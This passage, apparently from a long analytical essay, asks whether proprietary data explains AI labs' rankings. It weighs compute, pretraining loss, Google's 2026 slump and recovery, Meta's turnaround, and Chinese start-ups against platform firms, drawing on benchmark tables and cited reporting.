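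Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated a much larger contribution from data. They chose a published training recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora. With 10¹⁹ operations, better corpora cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 corpus had only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had voted for. The newest corpora came from crawls of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

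This is good evidence that data matters, but every corpus in the experiment was public, so the gains came from collecting and filtering pages that any lab could get. The gains may also be smaller for frontier models, as Patel and Han point out, because a large model can learn from mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity. If filtering matters less at the frontier and volume matters more, a large archive of ordinary posts and pages becomes more useful. Patel and Han add that labs train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla ratio calls for, which would use up the public stock sooner.

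Algorithmic progress also takes compute, since researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute with the same staff speeds up progress by 37%. The model evaluator METR had attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI tools, but Tadepalli reduces that share to under half after accounting for extra compute. The formula is based on another researcher's judgement rather than measurement, but it suggests how a firm without an archive of proprietary data could plausibly improve its methods by buying more compute.

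### The compute each lab can use

Compute can explain why OpenAI and Anthropic compete with much larger companies only if the two labs have enough of it. They rent most of their compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google and Meta own very many chips, but their AI labs get only some of them. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total.

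Anthropic's position in compute has improved quickly. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development.

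The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much such differences affect a model's loss. Suppose a firm that trains a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens triples its compute and divides the increase evenly between model size and text. With the 2022 constants, its loss falls by 0.018. If a rival has twice the text but no extra compute, its loss falls by 0.006. The first firm needs about 26 trillion tokens, but it could get close to the same result by repeating the text it already has.

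Compute doesn't determine the ranking either. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all came from OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Meta or Google. Yet neither Meta nor SpaceXAI had one of the three best models in December 2026. Anthropic may be missing from the compute list only because its newest models have no compute estimate, like about half the notable models in the database.

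### The labs' records of training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that bear more directly on pretraining, where a large archive should help most. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models before post-training, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that has produced new results in mathematics. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the right next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

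OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, and concludes that OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI was at or near the front for much of this time, so a lab could evidently compete without lowering its pretraining loss much.

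In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. Doubling a corpus of 15 trillion tokens should lower the loss on web text by 0.007 to 0.015, less than a tenth of the drop from a year at the new pace, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI measured its loss on code.

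People who have studied the bend explain it differently, but none of their explanations depends on a large archive. Pachocki expects a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, perhaps as soon as 2027, like the one AI has brought to mathematics. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of unused compute at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research, which fits that timing.

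Data could still be part of the explanation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that some gains may come from how much code is in the training mix, and he would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. A model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better, even if it has improved less at other things. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens and about the small test sample. Those problems could distort the size of the bend, though he doesn't think they created it.

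Data that a firm has owned for years is a poor explanation for a sudden change in its models' quality, because it should have raised their quality all along. OpenAI didn't acquire a search engine or a social network in February 2026. New data might have helped, such as synthetic text or code, but OpenAI would have collected or commissioned it rather than already owning it.

Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shows that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, and stresses that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. The two labs' curves can't show which is better at pretraining, because labs use different tokenizers and test data. Neither lab has a large archive. Google's curve, measured on the same text as the others, would be the most useful for judging the value of one, and Mowshowitz has called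 on Google to publish its scores.

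## Google's changing rank in 2025 and 2026

Google led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2025. Its best model had fallen to tenth place by early September 2026, but Google was back in first place by the end of October. This makes Google a useful test of whether proprietary data explains which labs lead, because its search index, YouTube archive and scanned books changed very little over the same period.

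### From first place to tenth and back

Gemini 3 Pro gave Google its first lead on November 18, 2025, three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). The release alarmed OpenAI enough that it declared an internal "code red", as Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, recalls. The later positions on the index were:

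| Date | Google's best model | Position among models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3rd | 48, behind GPT-5.2 with 50 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1st | 57, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 53 |
| Early September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10th | About 41 |
| September 30, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 8th | 53, level with GPT-6 Astra |
| October 28, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st | 59 |
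| November 18, 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 61, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

The index lists several models from each lab, so Argon could rank eighth while Google was back among the top three labs. Scores from different dates aren't comparable because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in February but 30 on the September version of the index.

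Google's next flagship after February was supposed to be Gemini 3.5 Pro. In May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the model would "roll out to everyone next month", according to eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target*. Google missed June and then a date in mid-July, but kept releasing Flash models, its smaller, cheaper Gemini models. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan in August that the best Flash model was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

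On August 5 Google reorganised its AI lab, DeepMind. Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, and the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers to found a start-up. Two days later, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, ranked Google eighth or ninth and wrote that its odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". Google topped the index less than twelve weeks later.

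Google reached first place with a quick run of releases. Argon went to selected users on September 30 and to everyone on October 13. Carbon, the model that took first place, also started with selected users. Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper model, came out on November 12, and Neon followed six days later.

### A late start on coding

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it hadn't made coding a priority. One said Google made the mistake in the summer of 2025, when it was focused on protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT in chatbots while its rivals worked on coding agents. An employee who had worked on model training gave a similar explanation in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

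Test results fit this explanation. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 54%, on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. In September, it scored about 4% on a harder version, while Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64%. Google's spokesperson also acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agent work.

Google had started to respond by April, setting up a coding "strike team" that included its co-founder Sergey Brin (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). By September, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of the runs on DeepSWE, a test of making changes to existing software, matching Claude Opus 5 at a fifth of the cost. Argon then scored 57% on the harder command-line test.

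Google's late start on coding is the proposed cause with the best evidence. Its archives gave it little advantage in coding, because labs have to make or buy most of the data for training coding agents. A firm that starts a year late has had a year less to build up that data.

### The change of training data in June

On July 16 Bloomberg reported that Google had updated Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, with disappointing results. Bloomberg spoke to ten current and former employees, but this detail came from one of them, according to The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*.

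This is the most direct evidence about data in the episode, but it is hard to interpret. Google would have had only two or three weeks to train on the new data and judge the result, so the change probably affected a late stage of training rather than a full pretraining run. The new data may have been poor, or the model's problem may have been something data couldn't fix. Nobody has reported whether the new data came from Google's own code, paid experts or other models. Still, Google may hold more data than any other developer, and it evidently couldn't use that data to fix the model quickly.

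Google didn't directly address the report about the data. Its spokesperson told Reuters that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" at low cost to customers.

### Departures

SemiAnalysis had told its clients months earlier that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, partly because so many people had left its reinforcement learning teams. Those departures could have hurt Google's coding agents, which were already weak and rely heavily on reinforcement learning. David Silver, who had led DeepMind's best-known reinforcement learning work, left to found a start-up. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI.

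*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates by the data company Zeki that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio was 22 at Anthropic and 5.7 at OpenAI in 2025. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of those who left and 15.6% of new hires.

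Departures probably explain less than these numbers suggest. Gemini 3.5 Pro was already late when Shazeer left, and former employees told Bloomberg that frustration with Google's position was one reason people were leaving. The delay may therefore have caused some departures. FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026) cites a statistical study of 157 model releases and 171 personnel moves, in which labs that lost more senior people later built better models than comparable labs. Competitors recruit from leading labs, so a lab can lose people because it is doing well.

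Google disputed that morale was holding back its models. It told Axios that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted them.

### Chips for customers and rivals

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. It uses some of them to train Gemini and rents or sells others through Google Cloud. Kan and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would directly buy more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to the hundreds of thousands it already rented. They attributed these deals to a lack of conviction at Google, which had signed long contracts with Gemini's competitors and could not take the chips back. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has called such sales a natural consequence of being a "platform company".

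Anthropic committed to spend $200 billion over five years on Google's cloud and chips, according to *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was $24.8 billion, up 82% from a year earlier.

Google's outright sales of TPUs were still small when it missed its June date. Kan and colleagues put them at about $1.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about 0.03 gigawatts of computing capacity at their price of $35 billion a gigawatt. The chips that Google rented out and the way it divided the rest are more likely causes of the delay. According to Dias's summary of an August Reuters report, coding and other work lacked resources because capacity was tight and Gemini's managers were quarrelling. Former employees also told Bloomberg that engineers who tried to use AI in their work often ran into capacity limits.

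A chip shortage would also help explain why Google kept releasing Flash models while its flagship stalled. Shao cites Wall Street Journal interviews in which people said that a Flash model takes less compute to modify, so several teams can test their ideas at once. Customers were also using Flash heavily, which gave Google a commercial reason to work on it first.

Google returned to first place even while it was selling and renting chips to others. It planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Its trouble probably came more from how few chips reached its coding teams than from an overall shortage. Its cloud business also helped Anthropic, a competitor without a large archive of proprietary data.

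### A discarded model and slow decisions

Google apparently discarded more than one version of Gemini 3.5 Pro. The Wall Street Journal reported that internal candidates hadn't improved enough over Flash, and FutureSearch wrote that Google seemed to have scrapped and rebuilt the base model (the model after pretraining) because it did badly at coding. Google didn't confirm this. In August its spokesperson said 3.5 Pro was in testing, and in early September its website still listed the model as "coming soon".

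If Google did scrap a base model, that would be more relevant to the value of its archive than any problem in post-training, because it would mean that the archive couldn't guarantee even a good base model. The archive could still be useful, since a pretraining run can fail for reasons unrelated to the text, such as a poor network design.

Other critics blame the way Google makes decisions. Kan and colleagues described its culture as "extremely bureaucratic, painfully slow, and strategically timid". They pointed out that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but couldn't release it because Google feared disrupting its main business. Bloomberg found that Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were all building coding tools, and that some engineers thought people should still write important code. According to Outlook Business' *Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro release over coding issues*,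 teams also had to fit Gemini into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube before a release. The services that supply much of Google's data may therefore have slowed its model releases.

Dias thinks Google is reluctant to build an assistant that finishes a job without showing a results page, because such an assistant would make Search and its advertising less necessary.

Google's culture and incentives, like its data archive, don't explain its changing rank well. Google was presumably just as bureaucratic in November 2025, when it led the index, and its search business was just as profitable. Slow decisions could worsen the effects of a late start on coding, but they can't by themselves explain why Google fell behind in 2026 and then recovered.

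### Google's account of the recovery

In a Financial Times interview published on November 29, Kavukcuoglu gave much of the credit to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. Sina's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that AI agents now control part of the compute for Gemini research and run experiments on it themselves. Kavukcuoglu said Google hadn't yet automated the whole cycle. He also said researchers had pinned the SemiAnalysis article to their desks as motivation and now wanted a retraction.

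The share of Google's code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to the safety report for Argon, as summarised in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance. Google has published useful but small gains from AlphaEvolve, one of its AI systems. It cut the training time of Gemini models by about 1% and freed 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

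Self-improvement may explain why Google's models got better faster, but it doesn't by itself explain why they caught up, because Google's rivals also use it. Anthropic has said that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. Self-improvement could still have helped Google gain ground if Google adopted it later than its rivals and was catching up in its use. Google hasn't published a test comparing its progress with and without AI agents.

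Kavukcuoglu also said that the team chose the research directions behind the recent models six or seven months earlier. That would be April or May 2026, around the time of the coding strike team and well before the August reorganisation. A rank on the index therefore partly reflects decisions made at least six months earlier. Much of the work behind Gemini 4 was probably under way when SemiAnalysis dismissed Google.

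FutureSearch, an outside forecaster, estimated in August that Google would release Gemini 4 to the public around June 2027, eight months later than it did. The forecast assumed that pretraining began in late July and would take at least a hundred days, but Argon reached its first users in about two months. Either Google trained it much faster than expected, or Argon came from a different training run.

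### Whether the archive kept Google within reach

Suppose that Google's lead over a given rival at time *t*, in index points, is

$$\text{lead}_t = h + m_t$$

where *h* is the advantage from its holdings and *m* is everything else, such as the quality of its post-training and the chips available to its coding teams. On the index of the day, Google led OpenAI's best model by 6 points in February. Just before Argon's release it trailed GPT-6 Astra by 12. If *h* stayed the same, it cancels out when one lead is subtracted from the other, so the 18-point fall came from *m*. (The number is rough, because the index changed in between.)

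For the same reason, the fall provides almost no evidence about the size of *h*. Without its archive, Google might have trailed by the same 12 points in September, or by 20. The only firm conclusion is that its holdings didn't give it a decisive advantage, which would have kept it in front even when other things went wrong.

Google's proprietary data may have kept it within reach of the leaders, since it arguably never fell very far and recovered quickly. But Google also kept its money, its chips and most of its staff throughout, and any of these could have had the same effect.

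Google held the same data, but it may also have started training on more of it. It could have relaxed its internal limits on search data or YouTube before Gemini 4 without outsiders knowing. In that case, *h* would have risen along with Google's rank. None of the public accounts of the recovery mentions this, but Google would have little reason to disclose it.

Google's user data grew during its slump. Dias notes that Gemini's share of prompts to AI assistants on Comscore's US panel rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. If gaining users quickly improved a lab's models, Google should have gained on OpenAI in those months, but it lost ground. The new conversations may not have had an effect until Gemini 4, although most chatbot conversations contain little that would help a coding agent.

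An archive of text should help most with factual recall, where Google's record is mixed. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than any other model on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis suggested that the model might be larger than its competitors, because recall rises with size. By September 2026, Argon got 50% right, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Carbon later led the test, partly because it was more willing to admit when it didn't know an answer. It guessed wrongly on 11% of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra. That willingness comes from how a lab trains a model to answer, not from how many facts the model has read.

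Google has been more consistently strong with images. Its models held the top three places on a test of visual reasoning in February. But its lead has narrowed even with images, as Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57% in November on Google's own test of work with complex visual files, one point above Neon.

Showing whether Google's proprietary data helps its models would require varying the data while keeping everything else constant. The best evidence would come from comparing two Gemini models, one trained with search data and one without, as Hassabis once suggested, and doing the same for YouTube data, both at close to frontier scale. Google could run these tests, but it has no obvious reason to publish the results.

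It would also help to know the pretraining loss of Google's base models during the slump. If they predicted text as well as OpenAI's did while Google ranked tenth, then pretraining was sound and the failure came after it, so the archive could still have been useful. If they predicted text less well, the archive couldn't have helped much.

The European Commission could let YouTube's creators refuse to have their videos used for training, and many might do so. This would be a natural experiment, because Google would lose training data on a known date while its chips and staff stayed the same. If Gemini's scores then fell on video but not on coding, the drop would be a good measure of how much the YouTube data had helped.

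## How other data-rich and data-poor firms have fared

Outsiders can't retrain Gemini without YouTube to measure how much that data helps, but they can compare AI firms that had large archives before they trained their first language model with firms that had none. This comparison is crude because the firms also differ in money, staff and chips.

The table below uses Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete.

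For each date, the table gives the score of each firm's best model so far and the firm's rank among the eleven. Epoch AI last updated these scores on September 1, 2026. The compute column gives a recent estimate for one of each firm's models, if available.

| Firm | Main holding | Compute for one model (operations) | March 1, 2025 | March 1, 2026 | September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search index, YouTube, scanned books | No recent estimate | 136.2 (4th) | 154.6 (3rd) | 157.1 (4th) |
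| Meta | Facebook and Instagram posts | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1) | 129.0 (8th) | 133.0 (9th) | 155.2 (8th) |
| SpaceXAI | Posts on X | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 130.8 (7th) | 152.1 (4th) | 156.2 (6th) |
| Microsoft | GitHub, LinkedIn, Bing | No recent estimate | 131.0 (6th) | No newer model | No newer model |
| Amazon | Product reviews, Twitch video | No recent estimate | 123.9 (9th) | No newer model | No newer model |
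| Alibaba | Shopping sites, Youku video | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (Qwen3-Max) | 133.4 (5th) | 147.2 (6th) | 156.4 (5th) |
| OpenAI | None at the start | 9.4 × 10²⁶ (GPT-6 Astra) | 142.7 (1st) | 156.2 (1st) | 161.7 (2nd) |
| Anthropic | None at the start | 3.3 × 10²⁵ (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 141.8 (2nd) | 155.0 (2nd) | 162.5 (1st) |
| DeepSeek | None at the start | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (V4 Pro) | 139.7 (3rd) | 146.5 (7th) | 155.2 (7th) |
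| Moonshot | None at the start | 5.8 × 10²⁴ (Kimi K2.5) | No model listed | 148.2 (5th) | 157.3 (3rd) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None at the start | 4.4 × 10²⁴ (GLM-4.7) | No model listed | 146.2 (8th) | 152.0 (9th) |

SpaceXAI's first score is misleadingly low because Epoch AI dates Grok 3 (139.1) to its developer release in April 2025, although X subscribers had it in February. The firms ranked third to eighth in September 2026 are nearly tied, since their 90% confidence intervals all overlap. Three days later, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third, followed by SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Zhipu and Google. Meta had released a newer model by then, but the two indexes also use different tests.

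Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and September 2026, 18 models set a new record on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. No other data-rich firm set a record. Google's two, set by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, lasted 16 and 23 days.

That count exaggerates OpenAI's dominance. Some of its records were set by tiny margins (GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points), and several came from "Pro" versions that use more compute on each answer. Google led the Artificial Analysis index in February and October 2026. Still, two firms that began without an archive have led for most of the past three and a half years.

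### Meta's failure and recovery

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics widely dismissed it as a dud, according to Fortune (2026). Its larger version, Maverick, scored 133.0, almost 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released a week earlier. Part of the gap arose because Maverick wasn't a reasoning model. But Maverick also did no better than DeepSeek-V3 (133.1), another non-reasoning model, released more than three months before it by a lab with no social network.

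The smaller version, Scout, shows that a large corpus does not guarantee a high score. Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens, including posts from its own services, and it scored 130.5. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 is a bigger model, which accounts for some of the difference in their scores.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta spent billions more on staff and equipment. The deal suggests Meta thought its own data, which included billions of posts and images, wasn't enough, although it may have wanted Wang and his colleagues more than Scale's products.

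The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was the first model Meta didn't release with open weights. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives it a score of 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's own test results deserve some suspicion, because the version of Maverick it entered on a user-vote site in 2025 wasn't the one it released. But Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, and Epoch AI's index also puts Muse Spark almost 20 points above Maverick.

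On August 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 passed Google's best released model on Epoch AI's index by about half a point, well within the margin of error. Gemini 3.7 Flash put Google ahead again eight days later. Nolan reported that Google also trailed Meta on the Artificial Analysis index that month. By late September, after Artificial Analysis had made its tests harder, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on that index, while the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.

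Meta had essentially the same posts when it failed and when it recovered, so they weren't enough to prevent the failure. Its leadership, researchers, access to expert data and willingness to keep models closed all changed in between. The posts could have made the recovery faster, for example by improving Muse Spark's grasp of many languages, but Meta hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without them.

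### SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it merged with X in March 2025. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, came within 0.6 points of the record on Epoch AI's index, closer than Meta has come since the index began.

Compute is a more likely cause of Grok 4's performance than posts from X. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after Grok 4, and it scored about 3 points higher. Epoch AI calls both estimates speculative, but even if each is off by a factor of two, Grok 4 probably used more compute. If posts from X had a large effect on general ability, xAI should have been ahead, because it had both the posts and the larger training run.

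User votes put SpaceXAI higher. Stanford HAI gives Arena's ratings for March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Training on posts might help a model write in a way people like. But xAI's 14-point lead over OpenAI means voters would prefer its answers only about 52% of the time, so any effect must be small.

Microsoft's absence from the top of Epoch AI's index is weak evidence about the value of its data. Microsoft had much less reason than Google to build a frontier model, because it had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and could use OpenAI's models in its products. Its contract with OpenAI also restricted its own work on the most advanced systems until late 2025. Its newest model on the index, Phi-4 from December 2024, is small but scored 131.0, more than Meta's best model at the time.

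Amazon's results may have a similar explanation, since it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service. Amazon's best model on Epoch AI's index, Nova Pro, scored 123.9 in December 2024, the lowest score in the table. Amazon has since released Ergo, an open-weight model that Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks as the best from an American developer, about six months behind the best closed models.

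Both companies decided it was easier to pay for access to a data-poor firm's models than to build a leading model from their own data. If they had expected that data to be decisive, they would probably have tried harder to use it themselves.

### The firms that started without archives

On March 1, 2025, the top three firms in the table were OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, none of which had started with a data archive. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later its Claude 3 Opus took the record on Epoch AI's index, beating GPT-4 by only 0.3 points.

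DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Its reasoning model R1 came out five weeks after the full version of OpenAI's o1 and scored 3 points lower on the index, ahead of every data-rich firm's best model at the time.

These firms could start without archives because much of the useful material was public or for sale. OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer short of data, since their users now send them huge numbers of chats and coding sessions. But they got that data after they had good models, so it can't explain their early success.

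In September 2026 the scores of the five firms without archives ranged from Zhipu's 152.0 to Anthropic's 162.5, while Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Alibaba, which have archives, were all within 2 points of each other. Something other than an archive must explain the spread among firms that all started without one. Compute is the obvious candidate, because OpenAI and Anthropic can buy far more advanced chips than the three Chinese labs, which American export controls restrict.

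Anthropic's case is harder to explain by compute alone. In its ranking of five American labs for the 2026 race, FutureSearch put Anthropic last on both data and compute, but first on the quality of its model:

| Lab | Model | Data | Compute | Talent | Automating its own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
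| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two such columns agree. If *d* is the difference between a lab's two ranks and *n* the number of labs, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For data and model quality, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ is −0.3. It is also −0.3 for compute, and 0.8 for both talent and automating research.

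These numbers are suggestive at best. With five labs, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily arise by chance. The ranks are also subjective, and forecasters may rate a lab's researchers highly because its model is good. But the forecasters were outsiders who thought data important enough to rank, and they weren't trying to show that it doesn't matter.

### Start-ups and platforms in China

China provides a second comparison, with different firms and a mostly separate set of websites. Baidu has run China's leading search engine since the early 2000s, Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, and ByteDance owns Douyin. Moonshot, founded in 2023, and DeepSeek have no comparable platform. The platform companies also have much more money and many more chips than the start-ups, so the comparison should favour them even if their data did not help.

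Baidu, the closest Chinese counterpart to Google, launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, before most of its Chinese competitors. But in February 2025 it added R1, a model from the start-up DeepSeek, to its search engine, and Tencent added R1 to WeChat's search. Both companies had their own models and far more Chinese text than DeepSeek.

Data-rich and data-poor firms are hard to compare because Epoch AI's index doesn't include any models from Baidu, Tencent or ByteDance. Their models aren't necessarily poor, and may just lack published results. Epoch AI scores only models with at least four test results, and it concentrates on those that might be near the frontier.

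Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which ranks models on professional tasks, does include Tencent. Tencent's Hy4 Preview scored 18.3%, not far behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (21.4%) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (20.3%). Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 38.3%. Tencent beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 (13.4%) and DeepSeek's V4 Pro (6.9%), and Moonshot and DeepSeek are the two start-ups that people most often cite as proof that data doesn't matter. However, this is only one company's test, and Moonshot has since released a better model.

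ByteDance has done best where its archive is most relevant. It makes some of the best video models, and its chatbot, Doubao, is among the most popular in China. But Doubao's popularity reflects ByteDance's commercial reach, since the company can promote it to everyone who uses Douyin.

Alibaba has the strongest record in general language models of any platform company. In September 2026 it was about a point behind Moonshot on Epoch AI's index and about a point ahead of DeepSeek. It has sometimes used more compute for a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max took about three and a half times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking came out six weeks later and scored 2 points higher. Six weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace would account for most of those 2 points, but probably not for the difference in compute.

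Xiaomi, which mainly makes phones, doesn't fit neatly among either the platforms or the start-ups. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), its MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model in April 2026. Xiaomi has money and customers but no well-known archive of text. This is consistent with the view that capital and good engineers are enough to get close to the frontier.

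### How far the best open-weight models trail

Chinese labs without large archives make most of the best open-weight models. The gap between those models and the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how much the labs lose by having less data and fewer chips.

Using scores from Artificial Analysis, Raschka calculated that on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Artificial Analysis had ranked it fourth when it launched in October, apparently counting labs rather than models. Amazon, which has much greater resources, trailed Moonshot by another three months.

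Other estimates of the gap are mostly larger:

- **General tests.** Epoch AI put the average gap on its index at four months, or 8 points, in the first part of 2026.
- **Cybersecurity.** In October, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.
- **Public and private tests.** *How far behind are open models?* collected about 110 results from 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

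The difference between public and private tests suggests that some developers of open models train for the public questions. Epoch AI warns that its index may understate the gap for this reason. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, standard tests give an incomplete picture because they run every model in the same simple setup, and the choice of tests also matters a lot. A US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 much further behind than Epoch AI's index did, mostly because of three of the evaluation's nine tests.

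Even a gap of eight to ten months would be small if proprietary data decided which labs lead. The trailing labs also have less compute, so data can account for only part of the gap. But distillation may hide some of the effect of having less proprietary data. If Moonshot and DeepSeek trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, their models have benefited indirectly from data that Anthropic collected or paid for, and would be further behind without it.

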